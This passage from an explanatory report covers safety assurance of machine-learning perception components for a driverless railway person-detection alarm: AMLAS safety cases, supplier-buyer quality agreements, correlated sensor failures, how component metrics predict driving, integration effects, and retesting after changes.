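To show that a component is safe enough, someone has to connect each test report to the claim it supports. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for doing this, which Paterson and colleagues illustrate with a stop-sign detector. It produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

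Engineers draw the argument as a diagram. The main claim is at the top, and they divide it into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one. They also write down the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it. AMLAS has six stages, each with a ready-made pattern that the engineers complete for their own component. For the railway, the result might look like this:

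| Stage | Claim | Evidence or context |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the railway has given it | ODD and description of the train |
| Requirements | A miss rate below 1% in every cell is what the train needs | Expert review or simulation |
| Data | The pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Data report |
| Training | The type of model and its settings suit the task | Development log and the developers' own tests |
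| Verification | The component meets the limits on pictures that the developers never used | Results per cell |
| Deployment | It still meets them on the train | Repeated tests on the cab computer, and monitoring plan |

The failure at night contradicts the verification claim, and more evidence from other cells will not change that. If the railway narrows the ODD, it changes the context of the main claim. If it adds a monitor, the deployment stage needs a new claim that the monitor recognises dirty lenses, supported by its own test report. Accepting the component with conditions therefore visibly changes the argument, and a reader can check whether anyone has supplied the missing evidence.

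Paterson and colleagues recommend that the verification data contain more of the difficult but realistic cases than normal service would. This is another reason to weight the cells before estimating a yearly miss rate.

AMLAS calls for safety requirements covering at least performance and robustness, so the railway has to add any claim about explanations itself. It should do so because a correct alarm could still mark only one of two people on the track. Paterson and colleagues report a similar hazard in a prostate cancer system, which could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had missed this hazard, and it came to light in deployment, after AMLAS had been applied to the system.

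The method assumes that engineers have correctly identified the hazards of the whole system, and Paterson and colleagues advise combining it with guidance for that system. Published applications in healthcare, cars and a wildfire alert system show that teams can complete such a safety case, but they are weaker evidence that the method makes the resulting products safer.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) starts from known weaknesses of AI instead of from the system's requirements. For each concern, engineers set goals, derive verifiable requirements, and collect evidence that the concern is absent. The paper demonstrates this on a detector that finds the track in camera images for a driverless regional train. The railway could use a list of these concerns to check its AMLAS argument for weaknesses that no requirement covers.

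### Agreements between supplier and buyer

A safety argument does not settle who must act if the component performs worse in service than in testing. *AI 品質合意フレームワーク解説書* (March 2026), a guide from Japan's AI 品質マネジメントイニシアティブ (AI Quality Management Initiative), provides forms for agreeing on this in advance.

The parties begin with a requirement sheet that describes the product, the applicable rules, the inputs and outputs, the users, and how the operating environment may change. This information determines what goes on the agreement sheet, which has three layers: what the business needs, which function meets that need, and how to verify the function. For the railway, the need could be that drivers receive no false reassurance, the function could be switching off the alarm when the lens is too dirty, and the verification could be a test of the monitor on 1,000 pictures.

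Each entry has one status for agreement (agreed, pending or not applicable) and another for fulfilment (fulfilled, partly fulfilled or not yet fulfilled). An agreed entry becomes fulfilled only when one party submits evidence and both parties confirm it. The parties also record who changed an entry, when and why.

The guide includes an invented example that closely resembles the railway component, a detector of people for self-driving cars. It excludes rain and snow that make visibility extremely low. Several of its limits would need additions before the railway could use them:

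| Subject | Limit in the example | What the railway would add |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at night | Mean average precision of at least 85%, against 90% in general | A miss rate for each cell, because this score combines misses, false detections and the fit of the boxes |
| Misses in important classes | At most 0.5% | The number of independent encounters and the confidence level |
| Explanations | Present for 100% of outputs | A test of whether they are faithful |
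| Falling performance | Alert at a drop of 5% or more | A smaller step, since a fall from 99% to 94% of people found means six times as many misses |
| Retraining | Every three months, or when drift appears | New acceptance tests for each version |

A table of responsibilities lists who does each task, who is ultimately accountable for it, who is consulted and who is informed. During operation, the user or provider carries out regular reviews, and the operations manager is accountable. When the model changes, the developer re-examines the agreement, the product owner or technical lead is accountable, and everyone involved is informed of the result. Companies can change these suggested assignments.

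When field conditions differ from test conditions, the guide relies on logs and drift detection, followed by a revised agreement. The railway's contract should be more specific. If the component misses 3% of people at a station within the ODD, the supplier investigates and repairs it. If the station is outside the ODD, the railway stops using the alarm there and can order an extension. Conditions that the ODD does not mention, such as track workers in jackets of a new colour, are harder to handle. The parties may argue about the cost for months, so the contract should name one person who can restrict the alarm the same day.

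A second example in the guide, a search assistant for company rules, resembles the railway's rule-book model. It must quote the relevant rule with every answer, and the quoted evidence must match in at least 95% of cases. When no rule applies, it must answer "unknown" and name a contact. AI 品質マネジメントイニシアティブ acknowledges that companies will need more detail for real business. It planned trials for the 2026 fiscal year.

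### Two sensors in the same snow

Suppose the train builder adds a lidar to the camera, so that the alarm fails only if both sensors miss a person. The camera's supplier reports an average miss rate of 1% and the lidar's supplier 2%. Multiplying these rates suggests that both sensors miss the same person in only 0.02% of encounters.

Now suppose that 5% of encounters occur in snow, where the camera misses 15% of people and the lidar 30%. To keep the averages at 1% and 2%, the miss rates in other weather must be about 0.26% and 0.53%:

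| Weather | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5% | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Other | 95% | 0.26% | 0.53% | 0.0014% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 2% | 0.23% |

The joint miss rate is 0.05 × 4.5% + 0.95 × 0.0014%, or about 0.23%. That is eleven times the rate calculated from the two averages, and snow accounts for more than 99% of it. An integrator who received only the averages could not have discovered either fact.

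Even the 0.23% figure assumes that the two sensors' misses are independent in any given weather. A small child far away in heavy snow may be hard for both sensors to detect. In the worst case, the lidar misses everyone the camera misses, in all weather, and the joint miss rate is 1%, the same as for the camera alone. The integrator therefore needs results from both sensors in the same cells, and preferably for the same encounters.

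The risk depends on which sensors the system combines. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the usual assumption that sensors fail independently works reasonably well in cases such as when direct sun blinds a camera but a radar continues to measure distance. A lidar may offer less protection. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light could overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, which significantly increased the number of safety violations.

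Some shared faults have causes other than the weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* also describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. Component tests on stored pictures would not reveal either type of fault.

### How well component scores predict driving

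Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, measured how closely component scores match the performance of a whole system. They put 16 lidar detectors, one at a time, into otherwise identical driving software. Each version drove 36 simulated routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The table gives the strength of the correlation between three component measures and the results on the road, ignoring the sign:

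| Component measure | Overall driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score, which also rates position, size, direction and speed | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |

The component measures took about four minutes to calculate, while the driving test took three days per detector, so a buyer can reasonably use the component measures to shorten a list of suppliers. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, which is another reason to report results by distance.

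The last row is surprising because it measures how detection errors change the car's plans. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) had argued for judging detectors by their effect on driving, since standard scores can penalise all errors alike. In scenes where their measure differed from standard ones, people agreed with theirs 79% of the time. Schreier and colleagues tested simpler planning measures, so the two results do not directly conflict.

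The study used one planner and one simulator, and the software received the lanes and traffic lights directly from the simulator. Half of the detectors were versions from halfway through training. This probably widened the differences in quality, so the correlation may be weaker among finished products that all perform well.

Planners, which choose the vehicle's path, are harder to judge from recordings. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores from open-loop tests, where a planner's choices do not affect what happens next, with scores from closed-loop tests, where they do. Across seven planners, the error in the predicted path was a poor predictor of the closed-loop driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the values in their table give about −0.14. A combined open-loop score for safety, progress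 and comfort correlated much more strongly with the driving score, at 0.90 across eight planners.

The collision part of that score had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving. The planner with the best open-loop collision score ranked third on the combined score but fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Collision tests can still be useful despite the weak correlation. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which left little difference to measure, and the driving score rewards progress as well as safety.

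A similar problem can occur between versions of one model. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of a driving model and found that better open-loop collision scores correlated with worse closed-loop driving, possibly because other road users in the recordings did not react to the car. So a supplier who retrains a planner and reports a better score on recordings has not yet shown that the planner drives better.

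### What only integration can show

Tests on stored pictures cannot check timing, because the test computer can take as long as it needs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that a converted model may run more slowly even where its answers stay correct. Suppose the cab computer needs 0.2 seconds for each picture and the camera supplies 30 a second. The computer processes only five a second, so if the software queues every picture, the delay grows steadily. After ten seconds, the latest result refers to a picture taken 8.3 seconds earlier. At 120 km/h, the train has travelled about 280 metres since then. The miss rate would not reveal this delay, because it would be the same on those pictures as in the component test.

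Feedback occurs when the system's actions change its later inputs. For example, an alarm makes the driver brake, the front of the train dips, and the camera points slightly lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a planner's small deviations can lead the vehicle into situations that produce larger ones. Feedback can also affect the next version of a component. If the railway saves pictures for retraining only after an alarm, the new training data will not include pictures of the people the component missed.

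Users' reliance on the component also changes the result. Suppose drivers without an alarm overlook 5% of people, and the component misses 1%. If these misses are independent, the driver and the component both miss the person in 0.05% of encounters. If drivers come to trust the alarm and overlook 30%, both miss the person in 0.3% of encounters, six times as often, although the component is unchanged. The driver trial in the simulator can give an early indication of this effect, but such trust may take months to develop.

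### An eye-disease detector in Thai clinics

Google's experience in Thailand shows how an accurate component can cause problems where it is used. The company had developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the eye. It was more than 90% accurate and could in principle return a result within ten minutes. Until then, nurses had sent photographs to specialists elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for an answer.

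For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to assess, partly because many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken. Slow internet connections also delayed results. After a rejection, the nurse might retake the photograph or send a possibly healthy patient to a specialist.

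Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, so the safeguard worked as its designers intended. But an accuracy figure for usable photographs leaves out the work that rejected ones create. If a system accepts 79% of photographs and is right about 95% of those, it gives a correct answer for only 75% of all photographs. For each cell, the railway should likewise ask for both the miss rate and the share of time the monitor has the alarm switched off.

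The fieldwork describes how problems arose in eleven clinics, so it cannot show how common they are elsewhere. A later study, *real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The detector was 94.7% accurate for vision-threatening disease, and specialists also read every image as a safety measure. The detector could therefore perform well in real clinics, but a clinic that removed the specialists would be using a different setup from the one studied.

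### What to test again after a change

The supplier and the railway should agree on the retests before the first train runs, because later each of them will have a reason to call a change minor. *Evaluate* advises more thorough regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) for AI than for ordinary software, since a change in parameters can have a large effect. Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment stage again whenever a new version of the component enters service. For the railway, a workable rule is:

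| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, even on the same data | Miss rates and false alarms in every tested cell, all explanation tests, and the comparison with the converted model |
| New camera or lens | Conversion of the ODD into pixels, miss rates on pictures from the new camera in every cell, the dirt sweep, the monitor, and explanations in the same cells |
| New line or station | Comparison of local conditions with the ODD, miss rates in cells with new backgrounds or close to the limit, and a search for new shortcuts |
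| New computer or software library | The same pictures through the old and new versions, processing time, and explanations |
| New detection threshold | Misses and false alarms, recalculated from stored scores, then confirmed on new pictures |
| New display or alarm procedure | The driver trial |

Retraining requires new results in every tested cell because every weight may have changed. At a new site the weights are the same, so earlier results still apply where the conditions really are the same. With a new camera, the supplier may be able to show on paired pictures that the differences are negligible, but it should provide that evidence before the railway shortens the list of cells to test.

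Before anyone retrains the component, engineers should find out why its inputs or results have changed. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies of monitoring in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* and warn that a statistical alert alone cannot separate a harmless change from a harmful one. Suppose the number of detections at one station falls by half. If the station is closed for repairs, the railway can wait. If passengers have started wearing winter coats that the component detects poorly, it needs new data and retraining. If an update has changed the camera's contrast, the engineers should restore the old setting and rerun the stored pictures. Retraining on the faulty pictures would adapt the component to a fault that may soon be repaired.
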